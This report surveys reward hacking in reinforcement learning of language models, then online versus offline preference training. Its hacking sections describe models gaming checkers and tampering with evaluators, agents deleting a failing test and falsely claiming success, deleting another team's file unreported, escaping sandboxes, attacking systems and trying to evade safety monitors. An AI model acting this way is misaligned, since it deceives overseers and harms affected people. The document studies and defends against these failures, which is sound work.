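When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, each update used 512 outputs, so a trick that turned up once in a thousand outputs would appear in about every second update. A trick that turned up once in a million would appear about five times in the whole run, and the policy might never learn it.

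GRPO reinforces the trick more strongly on harder questions. In a group of 16 where the trick succeeds once and all 15 honest attempts fail, the trick's advantage is +3.87. If 12 of the honest attempts succeed, it drops to +0.48, and if all 15 succeed, it is zero. A policy should therefore learn to cheat mainly on tasks it can't yet do, and most of all on tasks that nobody could do honestly. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern for policies that can alter their evaluator. Early attempts at tampering fail and the policy goes back to honest work, but tampering later succeeds most readily where honest rewards are scarce.

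Developers often train a model on another model's outputs before reinforcement learning. This step, known as distillation, can set the starting frequency of hacking. In one study, 1.2% of those outputs contained hacking. Two of the six models trained on them began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without distillation, two of eight models learned to hack, but their real performance only levelled off. The hacking examples seem to have made hacking more damaging, but the evidence that they made it more common is weak.

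EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test bed with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The team had unexpected trouble getting Qwen 3 models to hack through reinforcement learning. They suspect that these models don't carry the habit from one problem to the next, and so have to find each exploit again. In the distillation study, however, both models that collapsed were Qwen models, so whether a policy hacks evidently depends on the exploits and the training as well as the model family.

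### Trigger words in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues planted exploitable errors in their experiments with sums of decimal numbers. In one set of runs, the checker marked sums correctly but also accepted any output containing a chosen word. With an accurate checker, the policy's accuracy reached 85.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi. Accuracy ended at 0.6% when the chosen word was "python" and levelled off at 64.3% when it was "Certainly".

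The two words had such different effects because each policy adopted the way of writing in which its word normally appears, rather than simply inserting the word. One policy followed "Certainly!" with ordinary working that was mostly correct, while the other followed "python" with something that looked like code and a made-up result for a program that had never run. Once every output contained the word, every output earned the reward, so the group provided no further training signal. By then the "Certainly" policy had learned a good deal of arithmetic, but the "python" policy had stopped doing any.

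To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would receive under a perfect checker. Without dividing by the standard deviation, this equals the accuracy of those outputs minus the policy's overall accuracy. If the policy is right 20% of the time overall but only 5% of the time when it writes code, the conditional advantage of writing code is −0.15.

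They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers and found four typical outcomes.

| | Outputs with the trigger are better than average | Outputs with the trigger are worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger common at the start** | Accuracy levels off too low | Accuracy collapses |
| **Trigger rare at the start** | Trigger spreads, and accuracy levels off too low | Trigger fades and does little harm |

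Surprisingly, the bottom row shows that a rare trigger is more dangerous when it appears alongside good work, because the part of the reward earned by the good work helps the trigger spread. These are only tendencies, since each phrase had just one training run.

The policy failed to exploit another trigger, which worked only half the time. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low. False positives that the policy could not exploit still slowed training, much as random errors do.

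A checker's error rate at the start of training does not show how well training against it will go. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the true value, then changed it to accept only those on one side. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, and so had a higher J, but training against it went worse, especially for OLMo. Both checkers reward getting close to the true value, but the one-sided checker also rewards consistently erring in the accepted direction.

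Policies also learned to avoid false negatives. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo padded its English with repeated words until the language detector misclassified it. Both models still improved at arithmetic, so the checker's error only delayed their gains in accuracy, but neither produced the readable English a designer might have wanted.

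### Leaky tests that went unexploited

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether policies learn to exploit the false positives that occur naturally in real test suites. The study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP in two versions that differed only in the tests used to compute the reward. One version used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used an extended set of about 105 per task. The study ran each version five times, for 400 steps each, and evaluated both with the extended tests on tasks held back from training.

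The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the policies trained with them finished only 0.2 points behind on the held-back tasks. The upper end of the confidence interval for that gap was 0.75 points. Policies from two other model families gave similar results.

About half of the false rewards went to programs that were actually wrong, rather than resulting from harmless quirks of the extended tests. These programs were wrong in unrelated ways, and most looked like honest attempts. The largest group consisted of 55 different programs with no trick in common. The untrained models made the same mistakes at about the same rate as the models did throughout training.

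The formula for the combined push suggests why the mistakes did not spread. A wrong program that passed earned 1, the same as a correct one. On tasks the policy could do, t was therefore no higher than h, and the reward did not favour the bug. The policy also could not reuse a bug from one task on another, whereas it could reuse "python" on every sum.

Small models on short tasks may be unable to find anything better. Zhang's claims cover only training of up to 400 steps and models of about this size, while large AI developers train much larger models for many more steps.

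### What Anthropic found in its own training

Developers seldom publish what goes wrong in their training runs. Anthropic did so in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), prompted by incidents that summer in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a version from before these habits, changed the training environments that had produced them, and resumed training.

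By spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software and the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, even though they had already passed whatever review came before. That figure includes broken tasks and faulty configurations as well as exploitable rewards.

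In some cases, an automated monitor correctly flagged a flawed environment, but a human reviewer dismissed the warning as a false alarm and the environment stayed in training. At the end of August, Anthropic was still tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

To test what this care had prevented, the company deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its real environments that models had hacked in at least one run or that reviewers had found to be hackable. The resulting model strongly pursued high scores, even by harmful means. In simulated tests, it broke out of its sandbox (the sealed environment an agent is supposed to stay in) and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward function, tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on building biological weapons, and repeatedly tried to get past safety monitoring so it could cheat.

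Another language model simulated the results of every action, so nothing real was at risk. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same security simulations, so the hackable environments are the most likely cause. The experiment used a higher concentration of these environments than a normal run, which mixes them with many sound tasks, so it doesn't show how much harm a smaller share does. Anthropic suspects that environments it failed to catch contributed to the summer's incidents, but doesn't claim they were the only cause.

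Anthropic says that, in its wider experience, environments that allow cheating, or can't be solved without it, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. This fits the earlier arithmetic about difficulty. When a task is impossible to solve honestly, h is zero, so any trick that ever works earns more reward on average than an honest attempt.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

Learning to fool a test doesn't obviously make a model willing to attack a computer network, but Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment* had reported this kind of spread from cheating to other misbehaviour in November 2025. The researchers trained a model on documents describing ways to hack coding environments, then let it practise in real ones from the training of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its scores on all six tests of misbehaviour worsened at about the point when hacks succeeded in more than 2% of attempts.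 A comparison run used the same environments but discouraged hacking.

Because the model got the idea for the hacks from the documents, the study provides little evidence about how soon a model would discover them by itself. It is better evidence about what happens once a model has found them.

Less drastic training can have a similar effect. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of minor cheating, without reinforcement learning. The cheating carried over to tasks where it meant causing serious harm and evading oversight. The researchers caution that the model may have recognised the tasks as tests, which could have changed its behaviour.

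One explanation is that the policy learns a general aim along with the particular trick. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it forms a picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. During training, several leading models have reasoned explicitly about what the grader rewards without being prompted to. A model that has learned to satisfy whatever is checking its work can apply that aim anywhere, which would explain why Mythos Preview addressed reviewers who didn't exist.

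If this is right, a false positive spreads only when the policy treats it as cheating. Zhang notes that the wrong programs in the MBPP experiment looked like sincere attempts rather than cheating, but the experiment did not test whether this mattered.

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid showed them a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too. Most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

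### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publicly reports how AI models behave on safety tests. Its reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks and records the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports more of the results for the 20 models tested.

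| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

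Cheating here includes reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

With only 25 scenarios, a model that cheated every time in one and never in the others would score 4%. This is why the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8% and the order of the top few models means little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

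Cheating rates seem to be falling from one model to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and all the Gemini 4 models had rates below 20%, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, though Flash may not be a fair comparison if it is a smaller model. Anthropic has seen a similar drop in simulations based on its own security incidents. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. However, Anthropic warns that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

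Other tests from 2026 gave more worrying results. Their rates can't show a trend, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ, but they do show how much the setting affects cheating.

- Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%.
- Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 security challenges. Under ordinary instructions, cheating was involved in 37.1% of passes. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without the cheats.
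- The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.
- In Vaid's experiments, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could have seen anyone else do it. The instructions had told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted.

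Models may behave worst on security challenges, because these require persistence in getting round obstacles. In July, OpenAI agents working on a security benchmark escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

The problem looks milder in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, covers 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent failed to convert a test, deleted it, and then announced that it had converted the set of tests. At that rate, a developer running thousands of sessions a day would still get many false reports.

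### How well the remedies work

The obvious remedy is to find a checker's flaws before the policy exploits them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends stress-testing the checker with automatically generated outputs, and reports that even simple search can find false positives. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a checklist of eight flaws that recur in tests for agents.

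Repairing a grader can be cheap and effective. Gupta and Joshi report that hardening the graders in one set of agent tasks cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate. An automated loop repaired nine of 11 hackable coding tasks for $3.60. However, most of this evidence comes from tests of finished models, and a model in training gets far more chances to exploit the repaired grader.

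In one experiment that did continue into training, researchers fine-tuned a language-model judge to reject the meaningless outputs it had previously accepted. In ten runs against the hardened judge, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and none of the collapses seen with the original judge recurred. A fresh search then found new outputs that the policy hadn't reached and that the hardened judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

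**Reviewing environments.** A small audit can find tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. This count predicted well which tasks would later give false rewards (rank correlation 0.80). Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of those rewards. But the audit can only find mistakes the model already makes, so it would miss an exploit that needs a more capable policy. This is why Anthropic reviews environments both before and during runs.

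Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. When they used the perfect checker once every ten steps, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policy usually kept its trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The method helps where accurate checking is possible but too expensive for every output, as with a large test suite or a careful human review.

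Another remedy is to tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this setting. Anthropic calls this inoculation prompting and lists it among three measures that worked, alongside preventing the hacks and making the training more diverse. The model may still learn to hack, but it no longer learns that it is doing something forbidden, and the habit spreads less to other behaviour. Inoculation prompting doesn't help with the task itself, because a model that hacks with permission still isn't learning to write correct programs.

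Forbidding cheating when the model is in use can reduce it without eliminating it. Kouremetis tried a plain prohibition and then a stern one that listed banned behaviours and threatened automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the testing infrastructure, which is harder to detect and potentially more damaging.

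*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting hacks in programming tasks. A language model reading the agent's work was highly effective in clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. But in a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, a detector that compared ten attempts at a time scored at most 0.4 out of 1 on subtle hacks, which lay in what the code meant and left no obvious trace such as an edited test file.

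Developers can also use a monitor to adjust the reward. For Phi-4-mini, the model that overwrote its evaluator, researchers identified an internal signal associated with taking shortcuts and reduced the advantage of outputs where it was strong. Hacking fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. But a penalty also rewards any cheat that the monitor misses. Anthropic says it modified the monitor in its training environments to avoid giving models a reason to evade it. It also tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, because doing so could teach the model to hide what it is thinking.

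When agents work in teams, cheats have to be removed as well as detected. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, because the rejected work was still there to copy. Deleting such work from the shared record should work better than only labelling it.

### How it differs from over-optimising a reward model

Over-optimisation of a reward model is usually gradual, and a developer who stops near the peak of the curve keeps most of the gain. An exploit in a computed reward, however, can go unnoticed for a long time and then take over. In the formula f(1 − f)(t − h), the push towards a trigger that appears in 1% of outputs is only 4% of what it will be when the trigger appears in half of them. In one set of runs against a language-model judge, half the policies collapsed, mostly into writing nothing, and were stuck there within about 170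 steps. Such a run has no peak to aim for, and a KL penalty chosen for slow drift may not stop the collapse.

Exploits and over-optimisation both raise the training reward. Exploits are usually easier to spot by reading the outputs, because the same opening phrase or edited file keeps appearing. An over-optimised answer may be only slightly longer and more flattering than earlier ones, and developers need new human judgements to show that it is worse. With a computed reward, they can also run an easier check by scoring a sample with a stricter test suite and looking for a gap between the two scores. This would have revealed the 8.4 points of false reward on MBPP at the first step, although nobody reading those programs would have noticed a trick.

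A computed reward is also easier to repair than a reward model. A programmer can fix a faulty script and rerun the old exploit to confirm that it no longer works, whereas repairing a reward model requires new labels and may introduce a new weakness. This advantage is greatest for bugs and tampering. If the rule measures the wrong thing, the developer needs a new rule, and there may not be a good one.

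Fixing the check does not undo what the policy has already learned, which may include looking for cheats elsewhere. Anthropic lost only three days on Mythos Preview because the company noticed the problem early and had a clean version to return to. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic did not detect the tendency to hack until late in training.

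## Online feedback and fixed datasets

A policy discovers exploits because it is rewarded during training for outputs it samples itself. Training on a fixed dataset would prevent this and is simpler to run, but it usually produces a worse model. Researchers call the alternative to a fixed dataset online training, and they use "online" for two different things.

### Two meanings of online

"Online" can mean that the outputs come from the current policy, or that people or a checker judge new outputs during training. A training method can have either feature without the other.

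| | All judgements date from before training | New judgements arrive during training |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs come from a fixed source** | DPO on a stored set of labelled pairs | People compare answers from an unchanging language model while a reward model learns from their choices |
| **Outputs come from the current policy** | RLHF with a frozen reward model, as in InstructGPT | RLVR, where a checker grades every sample; RLHF with repeated rounds of labelling |

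In RLHF with a frozen reward model, only the outputs are online: the policy keeps generating new answers, but their scores are predictions based on labels that people gave earlier. A checker's rule and answer key also date from before training, but its result for a new answer does not depend on how closely that answer resembles older ones.

The top right combination is the least common. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) cites an example by Dwaracherla and colleagues, who improved a reward model by choosing comparisons for which its predictions were uncertain. They kept the language model fixed.

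### Why fresh outputs help

Suppose a policy tends to count 1 as a prime, so it says the primes below 20 add up to 78 instead of 77. A stored dataset pairs the right answer with another model's mistake, 86, which comes from counting 9 as a prime. Training on that pair makes 86 less likely, but this policy hardly ever wrote 86. If the policy answers the question itself, it writes 78, the checker rejects that answer, and the update makes it less likely. Once that mistake is rare, other mistakes make up more of the failures, and further updates make those less likely too.

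A reward model needs fresh outputs too, because its labels become outdated as the policy improves. The usual remedy is to label the new policy's answers and retrain both models, which *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes as effective but slow and expensive.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic tested whether newer comparisons produce a better policy. Anthropic trained one policy against a reward model built from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. The second policy's reward model used the same number of comparisons, but two-thirds of them were newer. Half of the newer comparisons were between answers from models already trained with RLHF, and half were between answers selected as the best of several samples. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Its data was also more varied, so the age of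 the comparisons may not explain the whole gain.

Answers from the RLHF models were harder to compare than answers from the early models. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with people on 74% of pairs from the early models but only 67% of pairs from the RLHF models. RLHF also makes a policy's answers more alike, which gives people fewer differences to judge, so Anthropic collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

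A checker can grade every sample at every training step because each check usually takes little time and no human attention, but people can't label samples that fast. Asghari and colleagues simulated feedback at that pace, updating a reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the policy matched one trained offline on 200,000.

A larger reward model acted as the rater in this experiment and labeled comparisons immediately. Skywork's annotators would have needed seven to ten weeks to label 20,000 comparisons, and training would have paused after each of about 300 batches. The best method also used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare, so the tenfold reduction in comparisons isn't due to fresh comparisons alone. Asghari and colleagues predict that at 1 million comparisons their method would need a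 thousand times fewer, but this extrapolates well beyond their data.

Developers collect human labels in large rounds. Anthropic's team typically ran a round each week, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

### Meta's comparison

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta measured how much fresh outputs matter on their own. They used one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate answers and trained another copy on them. In online training, the generating copy received the trained copy's parameters after every update. In semi-online training, it received them every 5, 10 or 100 updates. In offline training, it never received them, so every answer came from the original model.

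For maths, a checker compared answers with a key. For ordinary chat requests, a frozen reward model scored the answers, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair. The checker and reward model were the same in every setting, so better scoring can't explain the differences in results. The chat column shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares each answer with one from a reference model.

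| Training | Updates between copies | MATH-500 (trained with a checker) | AlpacaEval (trained with a reward model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | never copied | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | too unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| Online GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% |

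Fresh outputs helped with both kinds of reward, so the advantage of online training is separate from that of computed rewards. A developer who switches from DPO on stored human labels to RLVR changes both the source of the reward and the source of the outputs. Some of the improvement that seems to come from the checker may therefore come from sampling fresh outputs.

The chat gain is large, but its exact size is uncertain. With GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate rose from 38.3% offline to 60.1% online, a gain of 22 points instead of 30. Answers also grew longer during online training, probably because the reward model favours length, but the benchmark and the choice of final model both corrected for length. Repetition also put the offline run at a disadvantage. Only 32 updates covered all 1,000 chat prompts, so a full run of 1,500 updates would repeat the same pairs about 47 times. Online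 training used the same prompts but had new answers each time.

Semi-online training did about as well as fully online training, which suggests that a model can train on outputs from a slightly older version of itself without much harm. Semi-online training is also more efficient, because many machines can generate the outputs for the next 10 or 100 updates in parallel.

It also gives slower judges a little more time. With about 31 prompts per update, ten updates need at least 310 comparisons, which Skywork's annotators could label in less than a day. But the full run would need about 47,000, which would take them roughly four to five months.

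Online training on the maths problems made the policy's choice of each next token much more predictable, whichever algorithm the team used. Adding a bonus for variety did not reliably prevent this. With less variety, more groups have identical rewards and so provide no training signal. Chat training reduced variety less.

### Training with both rewards

Lanchantin and colleagues also tested whether skills learned from one reward carry over to the other kind of task. They used online DPO in every run and measured chat ability on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

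| Training | MATH-500 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.8 |
| Maths only, with a checker | 58.7% | 34.9 |
| Chat only, with a reward model | 35.0% | 50.4 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7% | 62.3 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3% | 61.2 |
| Both in every batch | 57.3% | 57.1 |

Chat training lowered maths accuracy by 12 points. Maths training raised the chat score by 7, which the team considers marginal. Some of that rise may not be transfer from maths to chat, since the chat benchmark, Arena-Hard, contains maths and coding requests.

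The order of training strongly affected maths performance. A model that learned maths first and chat second ended up worse at maths than before training. A model that learned chat first improved further at chat during the second stage, although that stage used only maths problems. Mixing both kinds of prompts in every batch gave nearly the full maths gain and a better chat score than chat training alone.

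The results favour mixing the rewards or training with the checker last for a developer who wants both abilities. They come from one 8-billion-parameter model. The combined runs also used more prompts than the chat run and could continue for up to ten times as many updates, so the extra training may account for some of the improvement in chat.

*RL's Razor* reports that models forget less when they learn a new task by reinforcement learning than by imitating examples, even when they end up equally good at it. The proposed reason is that learning from the policy's own outputs favours solutions close to the original model. Online chat training may well cause less forgetting than imitation would, but the model in Meta's experiment still got much worse at maths.

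### Why online training wins

The advantage of online feedback is easy to understand with a checker, which can provide new information about every answer. It is harder to explain when a frozen reward model scores the answers, because sampling more answers adds no new human judgements. Everything in the reward model came from the preference labels and the language model it started as, and offline DPO can use both.

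Swamy et al. (2026) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and offline training have the same solutions if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of preferences and training finds the best fit in each case. Yet online training did better in their experiments on summarising Reddit posts. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model and measured how often GPT-4o preferred its summaries to human ones. The rate was 49.7% after offline DPO and 52.2% after a second pass through the same data. Online DPO reached 56.1% from the same starting point, with the same human labels, loss function and number of updates as the single offline pass.

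One proposed explanation for the difference between reinforcement learning and offline DPO is the gap between generation and verification: a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. A network trained on limited data tends to find simple rules first, so the reward model learns a fairly simple rule for what makes a summary good. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that do well under that rule. Offline DPO needs more labels to find a good policy because it has to search among all policies, including many that fit the labels by accident.

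If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when writing is no harder than judging. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* describes two tests of this. When summaries had only two words, online training added about one point to the offline win rate (23.2% against 21.9%). When summaries were scored by their overlap with a hidden reference summary, online training added nothing.

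Both results have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a stored dataset may already include most of the good two-word summaries. In the other test, the reward model was never given the reference for a new post, so its feedback may have been poor.

A DPO policy can also act as a judge, scoring an answer by how much more likely training has made it. Such judges are usually less accurate than separate reward models. In support of their argument, Swamy et al. suggest that this is because a DPO policy has to learn to write good answers to be able to judge them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges this explanation.

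Razin and colleagues trained a small model in this way to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. It judged 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but never wrote a correct route. They also prove that such a model can separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin δ while the total probability of right answers rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), which is 148 when δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. A policy that starts with one chance in a trillion of writing a right answer could therefore learn to separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still have only about one chance in 7 billion of writing one.

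Razin and colleagues instead blame DPO's reliance on particular words. Raising a DPO policy's score for one answer may not raise its score for a paraphrase, whereas a separate reward model is better at treating the two alike. This is another reason to train a separate reward model, and it applies even if writing is no harder than judging. It doesn't refute the idea that a simple reward model narrows the search.

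The main rival explanation is coverage, meaning how well the sampled answers represent the differences that matter for the best policy. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) show that each round of online DPO can improve the data for the next. A slightly better policy produces more answers like those the best policy would produce, so comparing them is more informative.

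In their simplified model, C measures how poorly the starting policy covers the best one, R limits how far apart the two can be, and ε is the acceptable error. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the numbers of labels needed in the worst case are

offline: C / ε²

online: about ln(R/ε) rounds, each with the larger of C and R²/ε²

If C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, offline training needs 100,000 labels. Online training needs about four rounds of 2,500 labels, or 10,000 in total. Poor coverage at the start means both methods need more labels, but only in offline training does it keep adding to the number as the required precision increases.

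Kim and colleagues' experiments fit this account. Three passes of offline DPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's AlpacaEval score from 32.0% to 41.3%. Online DPO reached 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. The first round was no better than offline training because it also used the original model's answers.

The two accounts mostly explain different cases. The coverage proof assumes that a reliable judge gives new information in every round, as a checker or a person can. This assumption also fits Meta's experiments, where the offline model was trained on the judge's verdicts only for old answers. It doesn't fit the summarisation experiment, where the reward model was trained on the same labels as the offline policy and online training still did better by about 6 points. Explaining that result seems to require something like the generation-verification account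 or Razin and colleagues' explanation. The evidence for choosing between those two is thin, since it comes mainly from small models and a few tasks.

### Clicks from live users

Advertising seems like a good setting for online feedback because users react to new text without being hired to judge it. AdLlama learned from logged clicks on older, human-written ads. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, instead collected clicks on text that a language model had written for the purpose.

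A team at Alibaba wanted better product titles for its shopping platform. A model wrote five titles for each of 200,000 products, and the platform showed them alongside the human-written titles for two weeks, using 5% of its traffic. Whenever a new title had a higher click-through rate than the human one, the two became a preference pair. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 500,000 pairs, using a version of DPO.

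"Online" in the paper's title means that the clicks came from a live platform. The policy did not change while the clicks accumulated, and training began only after the test ended, so the training dataset was fixed. Chen and colleagues chose this approach because click data is noisy and slow to arrive. If each update had to wait two weeks for clicks, the 10,400 updates in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run would take 400 years.

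Two weeks was still too short for most products, because a few received most of the views. Models trained on pairs from products with at most 100 views picked the better title 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for models trained on pairs from products with more than 500 views. At a click-through rate of 3%, 100 views produce about three clicks, so a single extra click can decide which title wins.

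About half of the new titles beat the human one, which is roughly what chance would produce if all the titles were equally good. To find the more reliable wins, the team repeated the test on a second group of users. A pair counted fully if the new title won in both groups and half as much otherwise. This is a mild correction, since a title with no real advantage would still win the second test about half the time. Pairs with a larger difference in click-through rate also counted for more.

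The training worked despite the noise. In a new two-week test on a million other products, the trained model's titles beat the human ones for 60.2% of products and raised the overall click-through rate by 4.76%. Ordinary DPO on the same data raised it by 3.48%. After Alibaba introduced the model across the whole platform, its titles increased clicks by 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02% compared with human titles. These smaller gains are a better estimate of the method's value in normal use.

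Collecting the data also exposed real shoppers to untested titles. During the first test, the new titles lowered the click-through rate by 0.46%. Even if each of the two groups had 5% of traffic and saw only new titles, the platform would have lost less than 0.05% of its clicks. The loss depends heavily on how good the untested text is. Titles from a model that had only a simple prompt lowered the rate by 9.83%, about 21 times the 0.46% drop.

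Chen and colleagues limited the harm to shoppers by having the model imitate the style of titles that had already done well. As a result, the clicks provide little information about titles unlike those the platform already uses. Testing less familiar titles would provide more information but would also show more people bad text. A dull product title does shoppers very little harm, but the same experiment with medical or financial advice could do serious harm before the results came in.

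## When a computed reward can replace human labels

An answer key or a test suite avoids the delays and risks of live clicks, and a developer who has one may not need human labels at all. The case for dropping the labels rests on five premises:

1. The check captures what the designer wants.
2. The policy can't reach the check's errors, or the developer catches them.
3. The policy sometimes succeeds, so its attempts earn different rewards.
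4. The check can grade fresh outputs as fast as training produces them.
5. The gains carry over to the tasks people care about.

If all five conditions hold, preference labels add little besides cost and noise. If one fails, labels aren't necessarily better, because human judgments may not meet the conditions either. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study accepted many wrong programs, and no team of raters could judge every output of a long training run.

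### Support and objections

Chip design is a good example of a task where a computed reward captures the goal. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues point out in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) that a program can score a chip layout by its area and power consumption, while judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. The score works because engineers can list what they want from a layout. Nobody has a complete list for a summary or a piece of advice, and a reward computed from an incomplete list does not train a policy to preserve the qualities the list omits.

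The evidence on the second premise is mixed. Small policies did not learn to exploit leaky Python tests, but larger models have learned to exploit flawed training environments.

R1-Zero could already solve 15.6% of its AIME problems before training, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. On harder tasks, a model may have no successes. In Rad and colleagues' equation, a success rate of exactly zero never changes, however accurate the checker is.

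A script that compares numbers can easily grade as many outputs as training requires, but grading at that volume is impossible when the outcome takes weeks to appear. A model can predict the slow outcome, but the reward is then learned rather than computed from the outcome itself.

On the last premise, Lambert reports that improvements on training questions extend to unseen questions and to some unseen domains. This leaves open which domains improve, and so whether training a model on maths would help it write better letters.

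### Games and simulated robots

In a 2017 study, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on the same tasks with three sources of reward. Some agents trained on the true score, meaning the game's points or the robot's programmed reward. Others trained on a reward model that had learned from contractors' choices between short clips. A third group also used a learned reward model, but a program supplied synthetic labels by always choosing the clip with the higher true score. Comparing the results from human and synthetic labels isolates the effect of human judgment, while the effect of learning from choices between clips can be isolated by comparing synthetic labels with the true score.

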